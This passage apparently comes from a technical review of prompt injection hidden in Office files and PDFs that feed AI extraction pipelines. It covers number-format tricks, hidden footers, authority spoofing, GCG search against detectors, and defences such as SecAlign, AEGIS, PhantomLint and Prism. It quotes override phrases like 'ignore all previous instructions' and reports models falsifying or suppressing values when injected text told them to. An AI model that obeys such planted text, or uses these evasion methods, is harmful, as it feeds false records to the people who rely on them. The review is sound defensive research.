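Overall, 64% of the trials succeeded. This is an average across five attacks that Li designed and eight products that Li selected, with few documents per attack, so it does not predict how often an arbitrary crafted file would work. The rates for chat assistants and coding agents are not directly comparable, because the chat assistants received a general request to summarise the file, while the coding agents received a request suited to each document.

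According to their logs, the coding agents' results varied so much because they read the file in different ways. Copilot CLI and Codex mostly used the output of standard extraction tools. Claude Code and Antigravity opened the archive and inspected its parts, but each still failed on an attack that required a check it had not made. Claude Code found the footer but reported the stored number instead of the displayed one. Antigravity usually noticed the number format but missed the footer every time.

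Li concludes that the route from file to model matters more than the model. A smaller test on the document application Notion shows that the choice of model can still matter when it changes which tools the application uses. Notion lets users choose the model behind its assistant, and every model started with extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from that text, and the attacks succeeded in every trial. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to examine the rendered page, and no attack succeeded.

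Li removed these differences in a controlled test that kept the model and question the same and changed only the text. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 received either faulty text from markitdown or the text of a clean version of the document. The test covered four attacks and left out text-box order, because its effect depends on the extractor. All three models gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials of every attack when given the faulty text, and always answered correctly when given the clean text.

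The test shows that current models could not recover information that extraction had removed or changed. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, and a model without the footer could not have known that the pressure limit was 80 psi, so the result should not be taken as a failure of reading comprehension. The models might still have questioned an implausible value, but none did.

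### A displayed $1,000 and a stored 1,000,000

The number-format attack was the most successful of the five, misleading the products in 88% of its trials. It uses an ordinary Excel feature, a display rule that divides the stored number by one thousand, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 shows $1,000 on the screen. Li found that six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number and only Apache Tika applied the display rule.

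Suppose the amount is the total of three items that use the same rule. The item amounts here are invented.

| Line | Excel displays | Extractor returns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parts | $500 | 500,000 |
| Labour | $300 | 300,000 |
| Delivery | $200 | 200,000 |
| Total | $1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Both columns add up. In the controlled test, Claude Opus 5.5 compared the inflated total with the line items, which the extractor had also returned unscaled, and concluded that the total was consistent. The arithmetic was correct, but this check could never have found the error. If the extractor multiplies every displayed amount *a* by the same factor *k*, then

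*ka*₁ + *ka*₂ + … + *ka*ₙ = *k*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

The items still add up to the total for any value of *k*. A tax line calculated as a percentage of the total would pass for the same reason. To catch the error, the pipeline needs a figure that did not go through the same extraction, such as the amount on its own purchase order.

It is not always obvious whether the displayed or the stored number is correct. Accountants often put "$ thousands" above a column. A displayed 1,000 then means one million dollars, and the stored 1,000,000 is the true amount. A model that applied the heading to the stored number would report one billion. Without such a heading, a person may approve $1,000 while the pipeline records $1,000,000.

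### The same constructs in ordinary files

Many of these features are common in harmless documents. Li checked 2,229 Office files from a research collection and national open-data portals. Liu and Ming used their own scanner to look for PDF constructs in 5,000 files from the web and 4,722 academic papers.

| Files | Construct | Share of files |
|---|---|---:|
| Excel | Number format that materially changes a value | 7% |
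| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| Excel | Hidden row | 5% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| Word | Footer | 56% |
| Word | Text box | 12% |
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text beyond the edge of the slide | 5% |
| PDF, web / academic | Semantic override | 0.46% / 0.02% |
| PDF, web / academic | Hidden text | 0.48% / 0.11% |
| PDF, web / academic | Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% / 3.08% |
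| PDF, web / academic | Font-decoding ambiguity | 0.24% / 6.81% |

Footers and speaker notes are useless as warning signs, because a filter that flagged them would stop most Word documents and presentations. Semantic overrides in PDFs are rare enough to justify a closer look, although they appear in about 23 files, or 0.46% of the web sample. The high font-decoding rate in academic papers comes mostly from common typesetting software. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 flagged font-decoding cases and found them all harmless.

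These rates may not apply to a particular business. Li's files came largely from public bodies, and neither study sampled suppliers' invoices or test certificates. The rates also include many constructs that would never change an extracted value. For example, an extractor can drop a footer that contains only a page number without causing harm.

### What counts as visible to a person

Both studies defined what a person would see and compared the extracted text with that definition, but neither tested human reviewers. Liu and Ming themselves examined the pages in ten PDF programs and kept a document for the service tests only if the attacker's content was invisible in all ten.

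Li defined what a reviewer sees as the Office program's default view, which is print layout in Word, the sheet in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint. Li assumed that the reviewer does not reveal hidden text or inspect the file's code. What the reviewer sees also depends on the program, because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently.

Reviewers could see more than these definitions count as visible. Someone who clicks on the $1,000 total in Excel will find 1,000,000 in the formula bar, and someone who opens a presentation to edit it may see the speaker notes. Reviewers could also see less. Li counts the pressure limit in the pump manual's footer as visible, but a person in a hurry may never look there.

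## How injected text changes the extracted value

Injected text usually leaves the correct figure in place and adds other text. The output is then wrong only if the model gives the added text more weight, which depends on the model, the wording and the task. By contrast, when an extractor returns 21 kN for a printed 12 kN, the model has no correct figure to report.

### Five effects on the output

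Each of the five purposes that Watson and colleagues distinguish corresponds to a different kind of damage to a record. The examples again use the invented certificate for the steel bracket.

| Effect | Example | Would a format check notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding the task | The load field contains a slogan | Usually |
| Suppressing a fact | The list of test results leaves out the failed test | Only if the result is compulsory |
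| Falsifying a value | The load field contains 21 instead of 12 | No |
| Breaking the format | The load appears in a field nobody defined | Yes |
| Leaking data | A comments field contains a confidential reference number | Rarely |

A format check is a program that tests whether the output has the required fields, with values of the right type and within a permitted range. It stops most broken formats and many overrides before a person sees the record. A falsified load passes the check, and a suppressed result also passes if the format allows a blank field or a list of any length.

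Falsification and suppression therefore matter most for human review, because the record the reviewer sees looks normal. Suppression is harder to spot because everything left in the record can be correct, as in the summary that missed the pump manual's footer. To notice that a failure is missing, the reviewer has to check the certificate for results that aren't in the record.

### Six industrial tasks

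Watson's group tested all five effects on six tasks. The models converted a datasheet into a standard product record, summarised hazards from a safety data sheet, and wrote work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They also extracted compliance data from a supplier's quotation, wrote inspection reports from inspectors' notes, and classified goods on shipping manifests for customs. Some tasks need non-public data, so the researchers had each of the five models generate one document per task and then corrected the documents by hand. They gave the models these documents as plain text, so the experiment did not test the extractor.

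In half of the 3,000 attacks, the injected text was at a random place in the document, and in the other half it was at the end of the whole prompt. Overall, 1,953 attacks (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% in the document and 73.2% at the end of the prompt. A supplier normally controls only the document, so 57.0% is the more relevant figure. The results by task and by model combine both positions, so they probably overstate what a supplier could achieve.

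Falsification succeeded most often on every task, from 74% of trials for quotations to 97% for work orders. Overrides succeeded in 36% to 58% of trials, depending on the task, while format breaks and leaks succeeded in 61% to 71%. The success rate for suppression varied most, from 27% for work orders to 78% for inspection reports.

The differences between models were larger. Overall, attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They succeeded 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but falsification succeeded every time. The most robust model was a Claude Sonnet, at 10.7%. It followed none of the overrides, 1% of the format breaks, 2% of the leaks and 5% of the suppressions, but 45% of the falsifications. Falsification accounts for about 85% of the successful attacks against it, and the overall rate understates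 the risk of a false value by a factor of four.

Watson's group suggests that falsification works because it resembles an ordinary request. People often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs changing, so an injected instruction to change a figure looks less suspicious than one to abandon the task.

Some of these numbers are uncertain because a scoring program that searches for telltale text can misclassify a warning. In one quotation task, Claude wrote in a compliance field that the document contained an instruction to change the price to $0.01, and that it had ignored this and used the real total of $11,040.00. If the program was searching for the false price, it would have counted this failed attack as a success. In another case, the model's warning repeated the confidential reference number it was warning about, so the data leaked even though the model had flagged the attack.

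Suppression is harder to score because a successful attack leaves a fact out, and models also leave facts out when nobody attacks them. The researchers did not check whether the clean outputs were correct, so some of the spread between 27% and 78% may reflect which facts the models tend to include.

The paper has two discrepancies. Its list of models includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but its results refer to Claude Sonnet 5, so it is unclear which version the 10.7% belongs to. The stated design also implies more attacks than the paper reports. Six tasks, five documents, five models, two positions, five effects and three wordings of each make 4,500 attacks, while two wordings would make exactly 3,000.

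### Ratings in model-written peer reviews

In peer review, the extracted value is a rating that the model has to judge for itself. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models fill in the review form of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, for 1,000 papers submitted to it. Each model reviewed the papers with no injection, with a line calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, and with a line calling it really bad and asking for low ones. Keuper put the line in front of text already extracted from the PDF, so the experiment measures how the models respond to the line, not whether a hidden line survives extraction.

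The table gives the percentage of ratings that were "borderline accept" or better and the percentage that were not options on the form, such as a 4 on a scale that skips from 3 to 5. Of the human reviewers' ratings, 43% were "borderline accept" or better.

| Model | No injection | Favourable line | Unfavourable line | Invalid ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
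| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

Without the first column for comparison, the favourable line would seem far more effective than it was. Mistral Medium recommended acceptance for every paper that carried the line, but it also recommended 99% of the papers that did not. Among the first five models in the table, which responded strongly to the unfavourable line, only GPT-5-mini had much room to rise, from 54% to 100%. The unfavourable line is the better test of control because it took all five from recommending most papers to recommending none. An author would be unlikely to use it on their own paper, but a competitor might want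 to lower a supplier's rating in the same way.

The models at the bottom of the table look resistant, but more than half of their ratings broke the form's own rules. Keuper suggests that models may be easy to manipulate because they follow instructions precisely. A user who wants a completed form would choose one of the models at the top, which look less resistant.

Keuper also compared the text of the reviews and found that the injected lines had little effect on the summaries of the papers. These summaries were nearly as similar to human summaries as human summaries were to each other. An editor who checked the summary against the paper would probably find nothing wrong, but would learn little about the rating from that check.

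### Arithmetic questions in PDFs

In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection on simple sums such as 1 + 2, which have only one right answer, unlike judgments of a paper. They put the sums into PDFs as multiple-choice or true/false questions. Above each one, they added a line in black or white type telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025.

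For the sum 1 + 2, GPT-4o gave whichever letter the injected line named, whether the line was black or white. It answered E and Z when told to, although the options ended at D. A check that the answer is one of the options would reject E or Z but accept a wrong A. DeepSeek-V3 always followed the black line but never the white one. Extracted text normally carries no colour, so the white line may not have reached DeepSeek-V3.

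Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did better but not consistently. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the multiple-choice question correctly despite the black line. But on a true/false question, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer specified in the line.

The researchers then added a warning to the user's prompt, telling the model to ignore any instructions in the PDF to choose wrong answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered both single questions correctly in every recorded case, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the black line on the true/false question. A warning is easy to apply here because the model can work out 1 + 2 and recognise a wrong answer, but it could not check a bracket's load limit in the same way.

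The experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that an injected line can make a model answer even trivial questions wrongly. It does not establish a success rate, because they used four sets of questions and report one answer for each combination. Some of the records also look unreliable. In one table, DeepSeek-V3 answers Z with no injection present, although Z is not an option. The injected text in the same row called for Z, so the entry may be a copying error, or text may have carried over from an earlier trial.

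### Whether more capable models resist better

The industrial experiment suggests that large commercial models are safer than small open ones. Two benchmarks from 2026 support that only in part.

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested instructions inserted into documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens in four tasks: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising emails. An attack succeeded if, for example, the model gave a paper 8 or 9 out of 9 or shortlisted the candidate. They compared five familiar ways of inserting an instruction with a new one they call authority spoofing, in which the text claims to come from someone entitled to influence the decision, such as the conference organisers or a hiring manager.

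The wording of the attack made a large difference. GPT-4.1 shortlisted the candidate in 5% of trials without an attack, 18% to 29% with the older attacks, and 98% with authority spoofing. A buyer who had tested GPT-4.1 only with "ignore previous instructions" and similar attacks would have thought it fairly safe.

Newer models were somewhat more resistant, though not in every case. Averaged over the four tasks, authority spoofing succeeded in about 79% of trials on GPT-4o, 83% on GPT-4.1 and 61% on GPT-5.6, a 2026 model. GPT-5.6 produced the attacker's result in 8% of trials even without an attack. The success rate was 98% on both the small open model Qwen3.5-9B and its predecessor, Qwen3-8B. Each task had only 100 synthetic documents, so a single result is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is too small to be meaningful. All four tasks ask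 for a judgement or a summary, and copying a number from a table may be easier to protect.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They planted instructions, such as to upload a private key, in files and program output. Across 26,220 attacked runs without protection, the average success rate for 19 models was 19.6%. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-nano and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Attacks succeeded only slightly less often against models with higher scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test (correlation −0.28). The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, resulted from a spending limit that cut runs short, so it is not evidence of resistance.

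GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a normal step in the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, as judged by a model. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs. These tasks are very different from reading a certificate, but the results show that a model that finishes its job without complaint may still have acted on the injected text.

A better model can therefore lower the risk considerably, as the Claude results on industrial documents suggest, but neither its age nor its general ability predicts by how much. An average over several effects can also hide a weakness in the effect that matters.

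### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to put its user's request above anything it reads in a document. Usually, the training examples contain documents with injected instructions, and the correct answer ignores them. StruQ combines this with reserved markers that separate the request from the document. SecAlign uses pairs of answers, one to the user's request and one to the injected instruction, and trains the model to make the first more likely than the second.

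Such training can work very well against attacks like those in the examples. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with published results in which training lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B, an early open model, from 24.06% to 0.52%. Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, had attack success rates of 0% to 1% on three older benchmarks.

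It did much worse on long documents. Liu and colleagues tested several protections against authority spoofing on Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Protection | Papers | CVs | Emails | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Warning in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| Markers around the document | 100 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Request repeated after the document | 100 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
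| Meta SecAlign 8B | 100 | 100 | 40 | 71 |
| Detection and removal | 56 | 32 | 45 | 47 |

They attribute the failure to length, because an injected line is a small part of a long input and a trained defence may respond to it less. Their comparison with older benchmarks does not fully establish this. They say they used the same attack, one of the older kinds, on both the long documents and the older benchmarks, but the long-document figures equal the averages for authority spoofing. If those are the figures they used, the attack's wording differed as well as the input's length. Another of their tables gives 70% and 87% for unprotected emails and code where this one gives 97% and 94%, so small differences between rows are weak evidence. They tested only the 8B version of Meta SecAlign, and the 70B version may be stronger.

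### Marking untrusted text and warning the model

A pipeline's owner usually cannot retrain a commercial model but can change the prompt. The simplest change is to warn the model that the document may contain instructions it should not follow. The owner can also put markers before and after the document. A technique called spotlighting alters the document's text throughout, for instance by encoding it, so that the model can recognise every part of it as outside material.

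Warnings and markers barely helped in the long-document tests, but they greatly reduced attack success in the agent experiments. Nguyen's group chose 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without protection, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average across five models. Warnings reduced this rate to 14.3%, and labels around each piece of outside text to about 26%. Paraphrasing the outside text reduced it to about 42%, but made two of the five models slightly easier to attack.

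The difference may come from the content of the injected request. A warning gives an agent a reason to distrust a file containing a request for a private key. But a note that appears to come from the hiring manager does not resemble the attack described in the warning, and it concerns the decision the user requested. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. The result is consistent with the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can influence a model more than its label does.

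Warnings can also interfere with normal work. In the agent tests, they reduced Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate under attack by 16.9 percentage points, but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 42.4 points. An owner who adds a warning should check that the pipeline still extracts data correctly from clean documents.

### Detecting and removing instructions

A detector examines the document before the main model uses it. Some detectors are small models trained on examples of clean and injected text. Others examine a language model's internal states, the numbers inside it as it reads, because an instruction can leave a different pattern there than a statement of fact does.

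Wen's group built a detector of the second kind. It feeds the document to Llama 3.1 8B and measures two things in the middle of the network, the internal state at the last token and the changes that would make the model more likely to reply "Sure". A small classifier, trained on 200 examples, uses both measurements to predict whether the document contains an instruction. It correctly classified 99.6% of Wikipedia articles with familiar kinds of instruction and 96.9% of news articles with unfamiliar ones. Blocking the documents it flagged reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 33.57% to 0.12%.

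Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, describe a similar detector called AEGIS. It finds a direction in the internal states along which instructions differ most from facts, does this for several layers of the network, and lets the layers vote. The vote is meant to prevent false alarms. Suppose each of *L* layers wrongly flags a clean text with probability at most *β*, and an alarm needs at least *Γ* votes. If the layers err independently, the false alarm rate is at most

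exp(−2*L*(*Γ*/*L* − *β*)²)

With seven layers, a 10% error rate for each and four votes required, the limit is about 4.5%. But all seven layers belong to one model and process the same sentence, so a clean line that sounds like an order, such as "do not exceed 12 kN", could mislead most of them at once. The researchers acknowledge that the layers' errors may not be independent, in which case the limit may be too optimistic.

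AEGIS classified about 98.5% of short test inputs correctly. Its false alarm rate is 0.29% in the paper's text but 2.9% in the results table. The table is almost certainly right, because 2.9% false alarms and about 0.1% missed attacks average to the reported 1.5% error when half of the inputs are clean.

Detectors often fail on material unlike their training data. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one collection of documents and tested them on another. Detection rates stayed high, but the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 27% of clean documents, compared with at most 0.2% in the training collection. Detectors trained with injected instructions in only one part of the document also missed many instructions in other parts.

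A detector's results can reverse between studies. On the long documents in *LongPIBench*, PIShield raised no false alarms but missed 13% to 85% of attacks, depending on the task. On the short inputs used to test AEGIS, PIShield missed at most about 3% of attacks but flagged 82% of clean inputs. A buyer therefore needs results from their own kind of document. Safety data sheets would be a hard test because they are full of legitimate instructions such as "wear gloves" and "keep away from heat".

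Once a detector has flagged a document, a filter can try to remove the injected instruction and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this. One splits the document into sentences and drops those the detector flags. It removed 80% to 100% of injections and was more dependable overall. The other trains a model to pick out the injected passage. It removed 42% to 100% and did best when the instruction was at the end.

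Removal was also the strongest protection in the long-document table, although on every task at least 32% of attacks still succeeded. The detector that triggered it flagged 54% to 100% of clean documents, so the filter would search most clean documents for text to delete. If it deleted the sentence reporting the failed test, the protection itself would suppress a fact. Chen's group found that removal rarely deleted the answer to a question about a clean text, but they tested encyclopaedia-style passages, not certificates in which one line can decide the outcome.

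### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows or guesses which protection the pipeline uses and changes the text until it gets through. The best detector results are weak evidence of how well detectors would stop such an attacker. Wen's group inserted instructions from existing collections, and Chen's group in 2025 used five standard attacks. The AEGIS tests included three attacks that use automated search to improve the wording, but they ran with standard settings and the search wasn't aimed at AEGIS. One of the three had also supplied some of the training examples. The 0.12% reported for Wen's detector therefore applies only to one fixed set of attacks, and a determined supplier could do better.

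Even modest changes to injected text can weaken a defence. Chen's group trained both StruQ and their own filters on plain injected instructions. Both generalised poorly to text that pretends the user's request has been completed and then gives a new instruction. Authority spoofing similarly weakened defences that had performed well against older wording.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can adapt injected text more easily with automated search. One such method, GCG, measures how far the model is from producing the desired answer, uses the model's internal calculations to choose promising replacement tokens, and repeats. Against unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on every paper and CV, on 92% of code reviews and on 81% of emails. In principle, an attacker could also use GCG against detectors that rely on an open model's internal states, by searching for text that changes the answer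 while keeping the detector's score low.

Attackers can also adapt their injected text by trial and error. Nguyen's group cites a public competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models, including some with deployed defences, in more than 8,000 attacks. The competition tested agents rather than extraction, but an adversary with a private copy of the victim's document reader could use the same method.

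### Why a false claim escapes these protections

All of these protections are designed to stop the model from obeying instructions in the document. Wen and colleagues explicitly assume that an attack's success depends on the outside text containing instructions, but an injected claim contains none. If the certificate contains the remark "A retest gave 21 kN and replaces the earlier result", a model trained to rank instructions has no instruction there to rank, and a warning not to follow orders in the document does not apply. AEGIS looks for internal states that resemble instructions rather than facts, and this remark has the form of a fact.

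Training the detector on more examples would not solve the problem, because a certificate's text cannot establish whether the retest it reports took place. If an honest supplier carries out a retest and a dishonest one does not, both can submit the same certificate with the same remark. The detector's verdict depends only on the text it receives, so it will either pass both certificates, including the false one, or flag both, including the true one.

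A pipeline could instead flag any document that gives two loads for one bracket. A reviewer would then see the certificate with the false figure, but also every legitimate certificate that reports a retest. The check would miss a document that gives only the false figure.

The experiments give only indirect evidence of how often pure claims succeed. The falsification attacks in the industrial study instructed models to change a value, and the authority-spoofing text combined praise for a paper with a request for a high score. The high success rates of both suggest that models are vulnerable to text that gives them a plausible reason for the wrong answer, but they don't show how much of the effect would remain without the request.

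## Comparing the extracted text with the rendered page

A pipeline can automatically compare the extracted text with the rendered page before a reviewer sees the record. This can catch a hidden false claim, which filters that look for instructions miss, because the claim appears in the extracted text but not on the page. The comparison does not depend on wording, so it can also catch swapped digits and missing footers.

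The pipeline derives the *human view*, the text a person would see in the document, and compares it with the extractor's text. If the two differ, the pipeline can block the file, give the model the human view instead, or flag the record for the reviewer. The table shows this comparison for six altered versions of the bracket certificate.

| What the supplier did | Extractor's text | Page | Do they differ? |
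|---|---|---|---|
| Hid a line telling the model to report 21 kN | 12 kN and the line | 12 kN | Yes |
| Altered the font table | 21 kN | 12 kN | Yes |
| Put a temperature limit in a footer that the extractor skips | No limit | Limit | Yes |
| Stored the table's cells in a misleading order | Failure load 21 kN | Failure load 12 kN | Only in the order of the words |
| Printed a false remark about a retest | 12 kN and the remark | 12 kN and the remark | No |
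| Printed a false load | 21 kN | 21 kN | No |

Determining automatically what a person would see on the page is the hard part of this comparison. A program can read the text from an image of the page or apply the file format's display rules. Searching the file for constructs that often make the extracted text differ from the rendered page takes less computation.

### Reading an image of the page

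The most direct method is to render the page as an image and run optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies the letters in it. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a free tool that does this for PDFs and web pages in four steps.

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and looks in each for passages that resemble ten known phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" or "this candidate is well qualified".
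2. If it finds one, it draws the smallest region of the page that contains the block.
3. It runs OCR on that region and lists the words that are in the block but not in the image.
4. It reports a hidden prompt if those missing words overlap with the suspicious passage.

The tool has to compare each word with only a small region of the rendered page, because it would otherwise miss a hidden word that also appears visibly elsewhere on the page. Searching for suspicious phrases first saves time and prevents false alarms, since most OCR mistakes occur in passages without such phrases, which the tool never checks. The tool then uses the image to clear documents that visibly quote prompts, such as research papers about prompt injection, which a text-only detector would probably flag.

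Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden instruction in all 26 test files Murray had made. It also found at least part of the hidden text in all 113 real documents that concealed a prompt, mostly CVs and preprints, and flagged none of the six real documents with visible prompts. The remaining 3,257 were papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The tool wrongly flagged three of these, a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, because OCR failed on non-English letters and very small type. On a 2021 laptop, it took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per real document with a prompt, many of which were short CVs.

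The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the tool can detect prompts in unfamiliar words, because the sample contains few of them. Murray found most of the real documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list. The conference papers don't settle the question. The organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none, either because the authors had removed them before publication or because the tool missed them.

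The tool compares only text that resembles a prompt, which is a more serious limit for extraction pipelines. The figure 21 on the altered certificate would never reach the OCR step, and a hidden remark about a retest probably would not either. The tool also checks only for extracted words that are missing from the page, so it would not detect a footer that the extractor had dropped. Murray tested a malicious font that drew every character as a blank. This font hides words but does not replace them with others, so the test does not cover swapped digits.

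A pipeline could run OCR on every block instead, but it would then find many harmless differences. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium compared the text stored in a 317-page Canadian report with a model's reading of the page images. Across about 70,000 words, 3.34% differed. Most of the errors were in the stored text, which turned "COVID-19" into "COvID-19" and kept hundreds of hyphens from the ends of lines. A check that flagged every difference would have flagged this report hundreds of times, even though nobody had attacked the file. A full comparison therefore needs a way to ignore differences that cannot change an extracted value.

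### Applying the format's display rules

Office files allow a faster method, because their specification determines much of what a person sees. Li built a defence called Prism that computes this part of the human view without drawing the document. For a file *f*, the result is

*C*(*f*) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*)))))

Prism applies the formula from the inside out. It first collects every piece of text in the file, including headers, footers and cells. It then removes the pieces that the default view hides and applies the display formats, so the stored 1,000,000 becomes the displayed $1,000. Finally, it puts the pieces in order and joins them. The rules depend on context. For instance, Prism removes white text only if the page is also white, and keeps a footer only if the body refers to it.

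The specification leaves some cases ambiguous. In one of Li's examples, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid" and a floating text box contains the word "not". A person may read that the contract is valid or that it is not, depending on where a program places the box. Prism sends such cases to a second component, which renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look. Gemini 4, a model that can read images, then transcribes both versions. If the transcriptions agree, Prism uses their order. Otherwise, it flags the region as ambiguous.

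Prism does not use the drawings to decide values because they can be wrong. One of the two drawing programs misreads the number format in Li's budget spreadsheet, so an image from that program would have given the model a wrong total.

Prism restored the correct content in all five of Li's attacks. Li then made 28 more documents, seven for each of the four kinds of attack that the rules handle, and gave them to three current models. All 84 answers were wrong when the models received text from an ordinary extractor, and none were wrong with Prism's version. The drawing component recovered the correct order on all 14 slide layouts that had only one correct order, eight of which were attacks.

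Prism did well on attacks that its rules were written to handle. The 28 documents vary the wording, numbers and hiding place, but they are weak evidence about tricks Li did not anticipate. The rules do not yet cover chart text and print headers in Excel, or the places in PowerPoint files where text can be hidden. In a separate test, both the rules and a version of the drawing check that read a PDF's text layer missed text in half-point type. Li has not yet tested whether the version that reads images would catch it.

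The rules take about 0.5 milliseconds per file, and the extractor markitdown takes 63 milliseconds. Rendering and reading a document takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents need this slower step. Nearly all presentations need it. If 12 seconds is typical for the spreadsheets and Word documents that need it, the average across all files is about half a second per spreadsheet and 2.5 seconds per Word document.

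Li also ran Prism on 193 harmless Office files, and it flagged five, or 2.6%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. Several of the five files contained real differences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide, but Li counted these files as false alarms because nobody had planted the differences.

Li got the perfect correction results with Prism replacing the extractor, but measured the 2.6% false-alarm rate with Prism checking another extractor's output. The checking mode ignores whole lines that have only changed places, because legitimate presentations often store their text out of order. It would therefore miss some versions of the slide that reverses "Contractor indemnifies Client". Li does not report how many attacks the checking mode detects, so a buyer who plans only to flag files cannot assume it would detect them all.

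This method works less well for PDFs. The format specifies where each shape goes on the page, but a program still has to recognise that a shape is a "1", which amounts to reading an image.

### Scanning for suspicious constructs

A scanner searches the file's code for constructs that could make the rendered page and the extracted text differ, such as invisible text, replacement text, hidden layers and incomplete font information. It does this without reconstructing what a human reader would see. Liu and Ming's scanner takes under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the same papers and running OCR on them took over 20 seconds each.

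Each of the scanner's rules flagged the test file for the gap it was designed to detect, which is a minimum requirement. The scanner also flagged five of seven samples from another toolkit. It missed text in the document's metadata and text made of zero-width characters, which it was not designed to find. The other toolkit's own scanner detected only six of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps, and all six were forms of hidden text.

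Finding a construct with a scanner does not establish that the construct changed anything, as the harmless font problems in academic papers showed. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using their scanner to choose which files need a proper comparison of the rendered page and the extracted text.

Some extractors have built-in filters. OpenDataLoader, an extractor for language-model pipelines, advertises protection against hidden prompts in PDFs. In Liu and Ming's tests, it removed three of the 11 kinds of hidden text but missed the rest, along with an altered font table and two misleading reading orders. Commercial services showed similar gaps. Kimi K2.6 mostly suppressed hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters beside a visible code. A pipeline that extracts short values has more need to catch those few characters, since one extra digit can do more damage than a paragraph.

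A scanner can also learn its rules from examples. *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction, and the other 19,548 are clean originals or matched harmless variants. The variants make it harder for a detector to score well by recognising traces of the software that generated the files. All versions of a given base document are in the same set, either training or test.

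The researchers compared detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of attacks found:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

PromptGuard, an existing classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and found 25% of the attacks, for a score of 0.39. Two models that used only the PDF's structure scored 0.50 and 0.65, and a set of fixed rules scored 0.62. A hybrid detector that used both structure and text had the best credible score, 0.96. It found 971 of the 973 attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%.

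That 4% is an average over two groups, the harmless variants matched to the attacks and the clean originals. On a subset containing only the attacks and their matched variants, the hybrid detector was right 95.9% of the time. This implies that nearly all of the 78 false alarms were among the 973 variants, a rate of about 8%, and that the detector hardly ever flagged a clean original. The false-alarm rate in practice would depend on how many honest suppliers send files that resemble the variants.

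One detector scored a perfect 1.0 using only word frequencies, but it relied partly on markers and stock phrases left by the generator, so the researchers did not treat its score as good evidence. When the hybrid detector was trained without acrostics, which spell out an instruction with the first letters of words or lines, it scored acrostic files higher than their harmless partners in only 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. The test files are synthetic, one page long and altered only by hidden instructions. *CrackedPDFs* provides good evidence that a detector should use the PDF's structure as well as its text, but it does not show how well such a detector would find a swapped digit in a supplier's certificate.

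### Blocking, correcting and flagging

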